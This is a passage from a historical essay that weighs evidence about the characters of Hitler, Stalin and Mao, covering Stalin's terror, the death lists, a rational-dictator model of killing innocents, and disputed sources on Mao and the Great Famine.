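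The two positions are closer than the slogans suggest. Kershaw never thought Hitler dispensable, and Kay quotes him as absolutely certain that history would have run differently without Hitler. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen opposed Himmelfarb more sharply. As Coolidge and colleagues summarise him, he argued in 1996 that German society already carried the seeds of genocide and that someone else like Hitler could have brought it about. This is hard to reconcile with the records of the politicians who might realistically have governed in Hitler's place. Schleicher and Papen were authoritarians who might have stripped Jews of rights, but nothing in their records suggests that they planned to murder them.

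On this evidence, Hitler was indispensable because he had a fixed belief about the Jews and felt no pity for them. The hundreds of thousands who carried out the killing did not need to share his temperament, and psychologists who tested his captured subordinates found no single Nazi personality type. Nor did he need to enjoy the killing. When public protest over the murder of disabled patients grew awkward in August 1941, he ordered a halt to the gassings, which had killed some 70,000 people, but he never ordered a similar halt for the Jews. Doctors went on killing disabled patients more quietly, with drugs and starvation.

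## Stalin

Unlike Hitler, who put very little about the genocide in writing, Stalin signed hundreds of documents that sent people to their deaths, and historians have read many of them since the Soviet archives began to open in the 1990s. Few specialists now doubt that he directed the terror of 1937 and 1938. Specialists disagree about what sort of man he was by then, whether power had made him that way, and whether another ruler in his position would have signed the same papers.

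### How his character formed

Robert Tucker, an American political scientist, had a personal reason to study Stalin's mind. He worked at the US embassy in Moscow in the 1940s and married a Russian woman, whom the Soviet government would not let leave the country until Stalin was dead. His *Stalin as Revolutionary* (1973) uses the psychoanalyst Karen Horney's theory that a child who feels unsafe may form an idealised picture of himself and spend his adult life demanding that others confirm it.

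In Tucker's account, Stalin, born Iosif Dzhugashvili, had a drunken father who beat him and a mother who adored him. He came to see himself as a hero, took the nickname Koba from an avenging outlaw in a Georgian novel, and later cast himself as a second Lenin. His real record was more modest, especially in 1917, and the Old Bolsheviks, who had joined Lenin's party before the revolution, knew it. Anyone who failed to confirm the heroic picture became an enemy. This theory explains better than political calculation does why Stalin killed many people who had already lost every fight with him and had publicly grovelled.

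The evidence that childhood beatings damaged Stalin's character is thin. Much of it comes from Joseph Iremashvili, a schoolfriend who became a political opponent. He wrote in exile in Berlin in 1932 that undeserved beatings had made the boy as hard and heartless as his father. Stalin, who was not a disinterested witness either, told the German writer Emil Ludwig in 1931 that his parents had not treated him badly at all.

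Stephen Kotkin, an American historian, published the first volume of a biography in 2014 and gives Stalin's childhood little weight. *Persecution Complex*, a review of that volume in The American Scholar, finds no convincing evidence that Stalin suffered unusual harshness as a boy. Kotkin emphasizes politics instead. The Bolsheviks were a small party that had seized power by force in a peasant country surrounded by capitalist states, and they expected to find class enemies everywhere. Kotkin calls this "structural paranoia" and thinks Stalin's suspicions closely mirrored it. David-Fox (2016), in *The Leader and the System*, reviews Kotkin together with Oleg Khlevniuk, a Russian historian and expert on the archives of Stalin's inner circle. Khlevniuk also thinks the revolutionary movement and the struggle for power formed Stalin, rather than any abnormality of childhood or personality.

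But Lev Kamenev, Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov lived in the same besieged party and read the same books, and none of them became like Stalin. Kotkin could reply that none of them ever held Stalin's position. Deciding between the two accounts requires looking at how Stalin behaved before he had much power, and a few sources make this possible.

In 1914 Stalin shared a room in Siberian exile with Yakov Sverdlov, another Bolshevik. Sverdlov wrote in a letter that Stalin was a good fellow but too much of an individualist in everyday life, and the two soon stopped living together. The remark is credible because it is mundane and predates Stalin's rule, and it suggests he was a selfish roommate.

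In the summer of 1918 Lenin sent Stalin to collect grain in Tsaritsyn, the Volga city later renamed Stalingrad. Stalin interfered in the military command, arrested former tsarist officers serving in the Red Army, and had alleged plotters shot. Khlevniuk and Kotkin both treat Tsaritsyn as formative, and David-Fox describes the counterrevolutionary plots there as fabricated. Leon Trotsky, who ran the Red Army, demanded Stalin's recall. But Trotsky himself had every tenth man of one regiment shot for desertion that August, so willingness to kill did not set Stalin apart from his colleagues in the civil war. Inventing the conspiracy was more unusual, and Stalin did it nearly twenty years before the Great Terror, when he was one commissar among many.

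The shootings at Tsaritsyn took place before Stalin held supreme power, so they count against any version of Kotkin's account in which that power was the main cause of his brutality. They don't prove Tucker right either, since a revolution and a civil war came between Stalin's boyhood and the shootings.

There is also a popular anecdote, which Kotkin retells, about a group of Bolshevik leaders discussing the best thing in the world. Kamenev chose books and Rykov cognac. Stalin chose revenge on one's enemies. The story goes around in several versions, and it would have gained a good deal in the retelling once people knew what had happened to Kamenev and Rykov. (Stalin had both of them shot.)

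### Lenin's warning and the party machine

In April 1922 Stalin became General Secretary of the party's Central Committee. Lenin suffered a serious stroke the following month and more attacks in December. Between 23 December and 4 January he dictated notes for the next party congress, which people later called his Testament. He wrote that Stalin had gathered immense power as General Secretary and might not always use it carefully enough. In the postscript of 4 January he called Stalin too rude for the job and asked his comrades to find a way to replace him with someone more patient, more loyal, more polite and less capricious.

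Lenin, who had worked with Stalin for many years, dictated these notes before the Great Terror, so hindsight could not have influenced them. They are also milder than their reputation suggests. Lenin did not call Stalin cruel, and he criticised Trotsky, Bukharin and others in them.

Kotkin doubts that all of the late dictations are Lenin's. Following the Russian historian Valentin Sakharov, he suspects that Lenin's wife Nadezhda Krupskaya, his secretaries and perhaps Trotsky concocted parts of them. Khlevniuk is sure that Sakharov is wrong. As David-Fox reports, he asks why a conspirator as cunning as Stalin could not escape a forgery, and why no leading Bolshevik challenged the notes in the 1920s. David-Fox adds that Sakharov is plainly sympathetic to Stalin and that Kotkin never discusses two very critical assessments of Sakharov's book. Stalin's own conduct seems to settle most of the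 dispute, because he had good reason to call the notes a fake and did not. Instead, he told the Central Committee in October 1927 that he was indeed rude, towards people who rudely and treacherously tried to split the party.

Lenin's sister, Maria Ulyanova, gave conflicting accounts of his relations with Stalin, which shows why such testimony needs careful reading. In July 1926, in *Maria Il’inichna’s letters about Lenin and Stalin*, she told the party leadership that the opposition was wrong to speak of a break between the two men. In a private note, published decades after her death, she admitted that she had not told the whole truth and that Lenin had been very angry with Stalin.

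Khlevniuk thinks Lenin was rebalancing power among his lieutenants, as he often did, and that Stalin took the brunt largely by chance. He does not think the notes show that Lenin had recognized Stalin's true character. Lenin probably did not intend to remove him from the leadership. If so, the notes are good evidence that Stalin was rude and held an unusual concentration of power, but weak evidence that he was malevolent.

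The concentration of power came from the Secretariat's control over who got which job in the party. Provincial secretaries who owed their posts to Stalin went to the party congresses as delegates, the congresses elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee chose the Politburo, the small group that ran the country. Times Higher Education's *Stalin*, another review of Kotkin, describes the leadership as all but falling into Stalin's lap by spring 1922. The office cannot be the whole explanation, because Nikolai Krestinsky and then Vyacheslav Molotov had run the Secretariat before him and neither used it to become a dictator, though Lenin was still in good health for most of that time.

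Stalin's patience and disloyalty were decisive in his rise to power. When party leaders heard Lenin's notes in May 1924, Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev argued for keeping Stalin as general secretary because they feared Trotsky more. Stalin helped them defeat Trotsky, then joined Bukharin to defeat them, and by 1929 he had defeated Bukharin too. Each ally thought he was cleverer than Stalin. An ordinary ambitious politician might have done all this but let his defeated rivals live. Stalin had Kamenev and Zinoviev shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938, and a Soviet agent killed Trotsky in Mexico in 1940.

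Stalin's victory over Bukharin also mattered for the peasants, because Bukharin and Rykov opposed taking grain from the countryside by force. Stalin drove the peasants into collective farms and, as Kotkin stresses, persisted when the policy led to catastrophe. The famine of 1932–33 killed somewhere between five and nine million people, who should be counted separately from those shot.

### A diagnosis that may never have happened

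Vladimir Bekhterev was one of Russia's most eminent neurologists. In December 1927, aged 70, he came to Moscow for a congress and died within a day or so of visiting Stalin. According to a story in medical journals and encyclopaedias, he had told colleagues that he had just examined a paranoiac, and Stalin had him poisoned. If the story is true, an expert assessed Stalin's mental state in person ten years before the Great Terror.

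Accounts of Bekhterev's meeting with Stalin and his death differ. Smith, Bhugra, Van Voren and colleagues (2023), in *Mental health of political figures*, write that Bekhterev "supposedly" spoke of a paranoiac with a short, dry hand, that the details of the meeting are unknown, and that nobody performed an autopsy. Thomas (2012), in *Bekhterev, V. M*, refers to a withered arm and reports a hasty autopsy limited to the brain. He adds that strangers approached Bekhterev during the interval at the Bolshoi and gave him something to eat, possibly ice cream. Russian Life (2019) dates the visit to 24 December, while other accounts put it on the 23rd. ACNR, a neurology journal, repeats the suspicion of poisoning but notes that there is no proof.

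Reports from the time give much less detail. Sun (Auckland)'s *Psychiatrist’s Death* (1927), a two-sentence notice published on 27 December, gives heart failure as the cause of Bekhterev's death. The detailed versions appeared more than sixty years later, in the last years of the Soviet Union. Oleg Moroz, who published one in 1989, called his own account plausible but in need of further verification. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1857 г. родился Владимир Бехтерев*, some specialists object that a doctor of Bekhterev's standing would never have made a patient's diagnosis public.

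Bekhterev's death does look suspicious. The authorities cremated his body over his family's objections and later suppressed his work. But Soviet officials suppressed many scientists, and men of 70 do die suddenly. The story that Stalin had Bekhterev killed for calling him paranoid has survived because it fits what Stalin did later, which is a reason to distrust it. Even if Bekhterev did make the remark, it would prove little, because he had come to examine Stalin's arm.

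The Independent's *Brain illness could have affected Stalin's actions, secret diaries reveal* reports that Alexander Myasnikov, a doctor who attended Stalin's deathbed in 1953, thought brain disease may have fed Stalin's paranoia and ruthlessness. That might be true of his last years, but it cannot account for his conduct at Tsaritsyn in 1918, and there is no sign that his mind was failing in 1937, when he followed the terror in great detail.

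### Lists, quotas and beatings

On 25 February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told a closed session of the party congress about the death lists. The NKVD, the secret police, had listed people for trial by the highest military court, with their sentences already decided, and its chief, Nikolai Ezhov, sent the lists to Stalin for approval. Khrushchev counted 383 of them for 1937 and 1938. Muzeum Pamięci Sybiru, a Polish museum of Soviet deportations, points out that he did not mention that Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov and Mikoyan, who were sitting behind him, had also signed lists.

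Stalin signed more than 350 of the lists used for extrajudicial convictions in 1937 and 1938. The lists contain some 44,000 names, the great majority of them marked for shooting. Many of the people named were officials, officers and party members, some of whom Stalin had known for years. Researchers could not see the lists until the early 2000s, according to Yan Rachinsky's *“The Lists” of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938*.

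The people whose names Stalin saw were a small fraction of the victims. Meduza's *Questions you’re too embarrassed to ask about Stalin’s Great Terror* (2017) puts the total at no fewer than 1.7 million arrests and more than 700,000 executions. Most of the dead were workers, peasants, priests and members of national minorities, killed under quotas that Stalin set.

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, reconstruct how Stalin organised the mass shootings of 1937. On 3 July he telegraphed regional party secretaries to have the most hostile of the returned kulaks (supposedly rich peasants whom the state had deported) and criminals arrested and shot, and to report within five days how many they proposed to shoot and deport. Stalin usually spent the summer in the south, but that year he stayed in Moscow, and between 4 and 29 July he met Ezhov, the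 head of the secret police, fifteen times. On 30 July Ezhov issued Order No. 00447, which limited how many people each region could shoot (the "first category") and how many it could send to camp or prison (the "second category"). Three-man panels called troikas approved the sentences without a trial.

The order invited regions to ask for more, and they did. The limits and results under Order 00447 alone, as Gregory and colleagues give them, were these:

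| | To be shot | Camp or prison |
|---|---|---|
| Original limits, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 |
| Increases approved by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| Actual sentences | 386,798 | 380,599 |

Under the original order, 28% of the victims were to be shot. When the Politburo, by then effectively Stalin, raised the limits, 82% of the places it added were for shooting, compared with 43% of those the NKVD added on its own. The Politburo's increases therefore raised the proportion of victims to be shot as well as the total number of victims.

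The original limits and the Politburo's increases cover about 226,000 executions, nearly three-fifths of the total under Order 00447. The rest had only the NKVD's approval or none. Gregory and colleagues think this was useful to Stalin because he could blame the excesses on Ezhov, whom he removed in November 1938 and had shot in 1940. In *Lenin's Brain*, Gregory attributes 681,000 executions to Order 00447, but that is close to the total for all political executions in 1937 and 1938, which includes some 247,000 people shot in separate "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities. Moscow set no limits for those operations.

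Stalin also read interrogation transcripts and wrote instructions on them or in notes to Ezhov. In 1937 he asked whether it wasn't time to squeeze Alexander Beloborodov, an Old Bolshevik under arrest, and whether the man was in a prison or a hotel. He ordered the beating of Józef Unszlicht, a former deputy war commissar, for failing to name Polish agents region by region. In January 1939 he telegraphed party officials to confirm that the Central Committee had permitted "physical pressure" since 1937.

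These notes support Althaus and Baumann's claim that he gave instructions for torture. Their other claim, that he ordered victims' loved ones to watch, comes from a 2002 article by the political psychologist Betty Glad, and no evidence as direct as a signed note supports it. Even without that claim, there is evidence that he treated his colleagues' families viciously. He had the wives of Molotov, his own secretary and the Soviet head of state arrested while the husbands went on working for him. Molotov at first would not vote for his wife's arrest, then apologised for withholding his vote.

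Whether Stalin enjoyed any of this is harder to establish. *Scorched Earth* (Baberowski, 2012) opens with the novelist Martin Amis's claim that Stalin did it because he liked it. The best-known account comes from Alexander Orlov, a secret police officer who defected in 1938. Orlov wrote that at a party in December 1936 Stalin's bodyguard Karl Pauker acted out Zinoviev's last minutes, begging as two guards dragged him along, and that Stalin laughed until he could hardly breathe. But Orlov had been in Spain since September and must have heard the story from somebody else. The documents establish Stalin's callousness and spite beyond reasonable doubt, but the evidence of sadism is suggestive and mostly second-hand.

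### Fear of war and pressure from the regions

The historian James Harris argues in *The Great Fear* (2016), and in an earlier book with Sarah Davies, that Stalin was badly informed rather than irrationally paranoid. Soviet leaders expected a capitalist attack throughout the interwar years, and by 1937 they had good reason to. Japan held Manchuria, Hitler was rearming, and Germany and Japan had signed a pact against communism in November 1936. In Spain, one of Franco's generals had boasted of a "fifth column" of supporters inside Madrid. At home, collectivisation had given millions of people good reason to hate the government. Camps were releasing up to 60,000 former kulaks a month, and more than half the population said in the 1937 census that they believed in God.

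Secret policemen who failed to find conspiracies risked being accused of belonging to one. They found conspiracies everywhere, and each confession made the next report more alarming. A sane, cautious ruler who read these reports every day for fifteen years might conclude that he was surrounded by enemies. Molotov still defended the terror in the 1970s, saying that it had rid the country of a fifth column before the war.

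The national operations fit Harris's explanation well, since they targeted minorities with ties to hostile neighbours. The information was very poor. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people the NKVD arrested in its operation against Germans were German.

Stalin was partly to blame for the bad information, however, because he had authorised the beatings that produced the confessions. He also took precautions that made no military sense. Police arrested over half of the Red Army's high-ranking officers (Harris School of Public Policy, 2025), which suggests that he feared his own generals more than the Germans. In June 1941, he again wrongly suspected his own people when he dismissed his spies' accurate warnings of the German attack as disinformation.

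The American historian J. Arch Getty argued that the pressure for mass killing came from below Stalin, from regional party secretaries. The new constitution of 1936 promised secret ballots and restored the vote to priests, former kulaks and others who had lost it. The secretaries, who had long complained that the police were too soft, faced these voters in elections in December 1937. On Getty's reading, they pressed for a free hand, Stalin gave way, and Moscow set limits partly to keep the killing under control. Western Siberia fits this account. Its NKVD chief reported on 8 July that he could manage 10,924 victims in the first category, those to be shot, but the order of 30 July allowed him 5,000.

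Regional officials were enthusiastic, but they were responding to a telegram from Stalin that demanded numbers within five days. Gregory and colleagues make a comparison that weakens Getty's argument. During the 1930 campaign against the kulaks, some regions asked to exceed their limits, but the Central Committee refused and demanded exact compliance. That spring it also complained about the mistreatment of poorer peasants. In 1937 regions again asked to exceed their limits, and Stalin repeatedly agreed. When he decided to stop the mass operations, a single decree of 17 November 1938 ended them across the country.

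### Why a calculating dictator kills innocent people

Economists dislike explanations that stop at "Stalin was crazy", so Gregory and colleagues instead model a dictator who wants only to stay in power. Some of the population are enemies who would overthrow him if there were enough of them, and everyone else is passive. He can execute or imprison people, but his police make mistakes about who is an enemy.

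Suppose a dictator has 100 enemies in a town of 1,000 people, and a revolt succeeds if enemies exceed 5% of the population. With perfect information, he removes 53 of them. That leaves 47 enemies among 947 people, just under 5%, so a revolt would fail.

If the police judge each person correctly 90% of the time, they correctly label 90 of the 100 enemies but also mislabel 90 of the 900 passive people as enemies. Doctors face the same problem when they test for a rare disease. Because half of the people on the list are innocent, the dictator now has to remove about 111 people to reach safety.

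In general, if enemies make up a share α of the population, the danger line is θ, and a share q of the people on the police list are real enemies, then removing a share m leaves enemies at (α − qm) / (1 − m). Setting that equal to θ and solving gives

m = (α − θ) / (q − θ)

The number of victims rises as the list gets worse, because q falls towards θ. With the same town and the same danger line:

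| Police accuracy | People removed | Real enemies | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 90% | 111 | 56 | 55 |
| 80% | 194 | 60 | 134 |
| 70% | 321 | 66 | 255 |

An insecure dictator also removes more people. If enemies need only 2% of the town to succeed, then with 90% accuracy he removes 167 people, of whom 83 are innocent. He need not be hateful or deluded to do this. He knows that many of his victims are harmless and removes them anyway, which is the central claim of the published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011).

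Stalin sometimes spoke as if killing innocent people was acceptable when it also eliminated enemies. Gregory and colleagues quote him, via Baberowski, as saying that the goal was achieved even if only 5% of those killed were real enemies. Ezhov told his officers that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to get away. The share of arrested people whom the police executed or imprisoned rose from about a third in 1930 to 85% in 1937. In Gregory and colleagues' model, a higher rate is associated with worse information or more enemies.

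But Stalin's 5% does not work in the model. Suppose that 20 adults in every 1,000 were real enemies. Gregory and colleagues put executions and camp sentences in the campaigns of 1930–32 and 1937–38 at about 1.5% of adults, or 15 in every 1,000. If only 5% of those were enemies, the campaigns removed less than one enemy per 1,000 adults and left about 19. To halve the share of enemies among adults at that rate of error, Stalin would have had to remove a quarter of the adult population. The terror may plausibly have protected him by frightening everyone else, but the model does not include fear.

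The model also doesn't easily explain why 1937 was so much bloodier than 1930. In the model, a more secure dictator kills less, yet Stalin's hold on the party and the police was far stronger by 1937. Gregory and colleagues argue that by then he saw many more enemies, but they concede that Stalin decided who counted as an enemy. Their explanation therefore depends on his psychology, which they had hoped to avoid. They also acknowledge that three campaigns in one country can be consistent with the model but can't test it.

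The dictator's character in the model is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use it against the malevolence argument. He counts an innocent death only as a practical loss, such as one fewer worker. Gregory and colleagues deliberately set morality aside, and they describe the real Stalin as obsessed with power and unconstrained by conventional morality. Such a person would score very high on Machiavellianism and callousness, so rational choice and malevolence are compatible here. The model shows how a cold man with bad police could arrive at mass killing without being mad. A ruler who minded killing innocent people would have stopped long before the last row of the table.

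### After March 1953

Stalin died on 5 March 1953 after a stroke. His successors belonged to the same party, professed the same ideology and ran the same police and camps. Several had signed the death lists. In July 1937 Khrushchev, then Moscow party chief, had proposed 8,500 people for shooting. If the ideology or the institutions alone had driven the repression, it should have changed little after Stalin's death.

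On 27 March 1953, three weeks after Stalin died, the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. On 4 April they exonerated a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom Stalin had accused of murdering Soviet leaders, and Lavrenty Beria, now back in charge of the police, banned the beating of prisoners. By the Gulag's own count, its camps and colonies held 2.47 million people on 1 January 1953, 1.33 million a year later and 780,000 at the start of 1956. Soviet courts and tribunals sentenced 1,612 people to death for political crimes in 1952 and 198 in the first half of 1953.

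Stalin himself ordered an end to the mass shootings in November 1938, and political executions fell from about 329,000 that year to about 2,600 in 1939. Comparing the Soviet Union before and after his death therefore cannot show what a different leader would have done in 1937. It does provide evidence about the camps and the treatment of the elite, where he kept up the pressure until he died.

Other things had changed besides the ruler's character. The Soviet Union had won the war and built an atomic bomb, so the fear of invasion that Harris stresses had eased. The camps cost more than they earned, and prisoners at Norilsk and Vorkuta went on strike in the summer of 1953. Stalin's heirs also had selfish reasons to dismantle the terror, because it had begun to threaten them. Matthew Turner, in *Tyrant's End* (2023), describes Beria as out of favour and Georgy Malenkov and Khrushchev as under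 suspicion when Stalin died. A group replaced Stalin, rather than one kinder ruler, and David-Fox reports Khlevniuk's finding that the old collective leadership was back within days, with Molotov and Mikoyan restored to it. One death in one country isn't enough evidence to separate these causes, which is why economists have turned to statistical studies of many leaders' deaths.

Stalin's successors also used violence. They had Beria and six of his associates shot in December 1953, and they sent tanks into Hungary in 1956. But the speed of the change after Stalin's death is hard to explain without his personal influence. The camp economy had been losing money and his successors had been frightened for years, but none of them could act while he was alive. After the executions of Beria and some other police chiefs, leaders who lost power struggles were no longer killed. When Molotov, Malenkov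 and Kaganovich tried and failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957, Kaganovich, by Khrushchev's account, telephoned him and begged not to be treated as people had been under Stalin. Khrushchev sent him to run a potash works in the Urals, and Molotov went to Mongolia as ambassador.

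## Mao

Historians can see Stalin's signature on the death lists, but the Chinese Communist Party still keeps most of Mao's papers closed. Judgements of Mao's character therefore depend on a doctor's memoir, a bestselling biography and copies of speeches found in provincial archives, all of which specialists have disputed.

### The doctor's memoir

Li Zhisui, Mao's doctor for about two decades, described him in *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994) as suspicious, promiscuous and without feeling for other people. Li wrote that when a child acrobat fell and was badly hurt during a performance in Shanghai, the audience was horrified, but Mao went on talking and laughing and, as far as Li knew, never asked what had become of the child.

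Li had burned his diaries in 1966, when Red Guards were searching people's homes, and he later reconstructed events from memory. In 1995 Mao's former secretary, an earlier doctor and a nurse published a rebuttal accusing Li of exaggerating how close he had been to Mao. They were loyal to Mao and had their own reasons for writing it. The writer Tariq Ali, in *On Mao's Contradictions*, dismisses the memoirs of Mao's doctor and secretaries as gossip. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books writes that biographers no longer depend on Li alone but must still read him.

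Li Zhisui, Mao's doctor, is most believable when his memories don't fit his harsh portrait of Mao. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) notes that Li doubted Mao really knew what was happening during the famine. Li also recalled that Mao gave up meat in 1960 because people were starving. Both can be true only if Mao knew there was hunger but not how severe it was. If Li had been inventing Mao's cruelty, he would probably have left both out. Li's story about the acrobat is evidence that Mao was cold, but Li is the only witness to it.

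### Chang and Halliday's biography

Althaus and Baumann rely more heavily on *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005) by Jung Chang and her husband, Jon Halliday. They cite it for the claims that Mao enjoyed torture and acted out what the victims had gone through. Chang's family had suffered badly in the Cultural Revolution. She and Halliday spent well over a decade on the book and named 363 interviewees in 38 countries. They portray Mao as a lazy, sadistic man without ideals who won power because he was more vicious than his rivals. The American journalist Edgar Snow, by contrast, had portrayed him favourably in the 1930s.

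Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, reviewed Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's *Mao: The Unknown Story* in the London Review of Books in November 2005. Nathan was himself critical of Mao and had written the foreword to the memoir by Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui. He objected that readers could not check many of the book's discoveries, which came from anonymous interviews or from documents whose location Chang and Halliday did not give. He accepted that scholars of China have to use anonymous sources, as he had himself, but said that Chang and Halliday did not explain how they found their sources, why those sources talked or how their accounts were confirmed.

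Several of the claims Nathan picked out bear directly on whether Mao was cruel. One is that Mao had a rival, Wang Ming, poisoned in the 1940s. Chang and Halliday cite the findings of an official inquiry without saying where readers can see them, and in reply they suggested that Nathan look at Wang's papers in Russia. Another is that Mao deliberately led his own troops into a disaster at Tucheng in 1935. Chang and Halliday answered that Mao had twice called the battle a defeat. They may be right about that, but it doesn't show that he intended to lose.

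The most serious claim concerns Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, who died in custody in 1969. Chang and Halliday write that Mao turned down a death sentence for Liu because he preferred that Liu die slowly, and that he took pleasure in the slow death. Nathan traced three assertions in this account to interviews with Liu's widow and an unnamed member of another leader's family. Chang and Halliday replied that their main source was written. Nathan did not dispute how Liu died, but he maintained that the three assertions depended on interviews alone.

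Nathan also granted that some of the findings might prove true, and that nobody had made fuller use of the memoirs of Mao's colleagues and victims. He called the result "a possible but not a plausible Mao". Other reviews were harsher, and China Heritage's *I'm So Ronree* classes the book as fiction. Until someone confirms the stories of Mao's enjoyment from a source other scholars can read, they should carry almost no weight in an argument about his personality.

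### The remark about half the people

The historian Frank Dikötter used well over a thousand documents from provincial, city and county archives for *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). The documents give vivid evidence of violence in the villages, but Ó Gráda points out that they do not cover Henan and Anhui, two of the worst-hit provinces.

Much of the argument about Mao's attitude to the famine concerns a few lines from a party meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959. Dikötter writes in *Key Arguments* that Mao ordered the party to procure up to a third of all the grain, then said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. In *A calamity made by man*, a review of two books on the famine, O'Neill calls the remark irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it.

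Dikötter found his copy of the minutes in the archives of Gansu province. A second set from Hebei province, dated 26 March, is in the Wilson Center's *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959). In it, Bo Yibo, an economic planner, was explaining that industry had fallen behind its plan. When he came to the projects that would have to be cut, Deng Xiaoping, then the party's general secretary, interrupted to say that the cutting must be bloody. Mao complained that people were too kind-hearted about industry and said that scattering their strength would wreck the Leap. If nobody has enough to eat, he asked, does everyone die, or only half? He then said he favoured all 1,078 projects if they could be finished, but questioned attempting so many if they could not.

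In this version Mao seems to be talking about building projects, none of which would be finished if steel and cement went to all of them. The Gansu minutes also include a call to cut the projects from 1,078 to 500, which Mao's biographer Philip Short criticises Dikötter for leaving out. Mao talked in this way throughout the meeting. At another point he hoped that industry would produce a Qin Shi Huang, an emperor notorious for his brutality.

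Dikötter has replied that it would be a very strange metaphor to use at a meeting about a collapsing economy while famine was spreading. He has a point, because someone distressed by starvation would not have used it. But a callous metaphor does not show that Mao had decided to let people die. The remark about grain is better evidence, though it is also ambiguous. Mao reasoned that the peasants would not rebel if the state took no more than a third of the grain, which can be read as a limit as well as a demand.

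### What the record supports

The best evidence of Mao's ruthlessness does not depend on how these disputes are resolved, and some of it dates from long before he ruled China.

In 1927, when he was 33, Mao published a report on the peasant uprising in his home province of Hunan. He praised peasants who paraded landlords through the streets in paper hats, approved of executing the worst landlords, and wrote that every rural area needed a short period of terror.

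Three years later he was a leader of a Communist base area in Jiangxi, where he launched a hunt for members of the AB League, a supposed Nationalist spy ring. Interrogators tortured suspects until they named others. In December 1930 Mao reported that the army had uncovered more than 4,400 members, and the purge killed thousands of Communists. The purge resembles Stalin's use of invented plots at Tsaritsyn. But Communist leaders in other base areas carried out similar purges, some of them just as bloody, so the Jiangxi killings do not set Mao apart from his colleagues.

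Mao's role in the campaign against "counterrevolutionaries" of 1950 and 1951 is clearer. He proposed executing about one person in every thousand, sent telegrams telling cities that they were killing too few, and later told some regions to slow down. The government later counted 712,000 executions. This was mass killing by quota, much like Stalin's in 1937. It is the firmest support for the claim by Althaus and Baumann that people died on Mao's detailed instructions, but those instructions concerned numbers and don't show whether he enjoyed the killing.

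### How the famine happened

In November 1957 Mao said that China would overtake Britain in industrial output within fifteen years. More cautious leaders had tried to slow economic growth, but, according to ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*, Mao cowed Prime Minister Zhou Enlai and the planners before the Great Leap Forward began. In 1958 the party set out to double steel output in a single year, to 10.7 million tonnes. Tens of millions of peasants left the fields to build dams and feed backyard furnaces, which turned cooking pots into mostly useless metal. The party also merged nearly all farming households into some 26,000 communes, where people ate in public canteens.

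Officials reported false harvests because of the targets. Those who promised record crops won praise, so their neighbours promised more. James C. Scott, writing in the London Review of Books, describes a "competitive frenzy" among provincial officials to promise impossible harvests. The government announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real figure was about 200 million. In August 1958, while visiting a model county, Mao wondered aloud what the peasants would do with so much extra food.

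The state then took its share of the imaginary harvest. The official figures, which statisticians corrected much later, show what happened:

| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Taken by the state (million tonnes) | Share taken | Share after resale to villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 48 | 25% | 17% |
| 1958 | 200 | 59 | 29% | 21% |
| 1959 | 170 | 67 | 40% | 28% |
| 1960 | 144 | 51 | 36% | 22% |
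| 1961 | 148 | 40 | 27% | 17% |

The state took the most grain in 1959, both in tonnes and as a share of the harvest, which had already fallen by 15%. It also exported over 4 million tonnes that year, partly to pay for machinery. At 200 kilograms per person, those exports would have fed about 20 million people for a year.

Mao had received warnings. In October 1958 he expressed concern about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan province, and in April 1959 he circulated a report that some 25 million people were short of food. That spring he also told officials to set realistic targets and return property that the communes had seized. According to Radio Free Asia's *Mao's Great Famine Reexamined*, the official party history says that Mao worked hard to correct the Leap's problems, but Dikötter calls this simply untrue. The official history is partly right about the spring of 1959.

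In July the leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort, to continue the correction. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and a peasant's son, wrote Mao a private letter that credited the Leap with successes but criticised its waste and "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". Ó Gráda points out that Peng's protests were less about famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase. Mao had the letter printed and circulated. On 23 July he attacked Peng's position in a speech and threatened to go back to the countryside and raise another army if the current one followed Peng. He accepted some responsibility for the steel campaign, but in the version printed in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung* he blamed the seizures of property mainly on county and commune officials.

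Peng lost his post, the correction stopped, and over the following months the party branded more than three million members and officials as "right opportunists". Officials now risked the same label as Peng if they reported hunger, so many instead searched villages for hidden grain and beat people who had none. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan of about eight million people, around one million died. Militias blocked the roads to keep people from leaving.

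A report on Xinyang reached Mao in late October 1960. Ó Gráda points out that even Dikötter's book describes Mao as visibly shaken. He blamed counterrevolutionaries, but he also had abusive officials removed, and in the same month he ordered a million workers in Gansu to return from industry to farming. The party allowed private plots again and in 1961 began importing large amounts of grain. These measures could have come a year earlier if Mao had not turned on Peng.

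### How many died

*The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (Garnaut, 2014) traces the estimates of the famine's death toll and the politics behind them. The American demographer Ansley Coale gave the first clear indication of the famine's scale in 1981. Judith Banister, Gérard Calot and a team led by Basil Ashton worked from the same newly released Chinese statistics. In China, the demographer Jiang Zhenghua, the former statistics chief Li Chengrui and the historian Cao Shuji made their own calculations. Yang Jisheng, a journalist at the state news agency, used his position to get into provincial archives for his book *Tombstone*. Sun Jingxian, a mathematician without training in demography, disputes all of these figures. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province* compares the highest totals, including the one in Chang and Halliday's biography.

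| Estimate by | Deaths above normal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | under 2.5 million | treats most of the missing as unregistered migrants |
| Jiang | 17 million | official statistics, corrected |
| Li Chengrui | 22 million | Coale's and Jiang's work |
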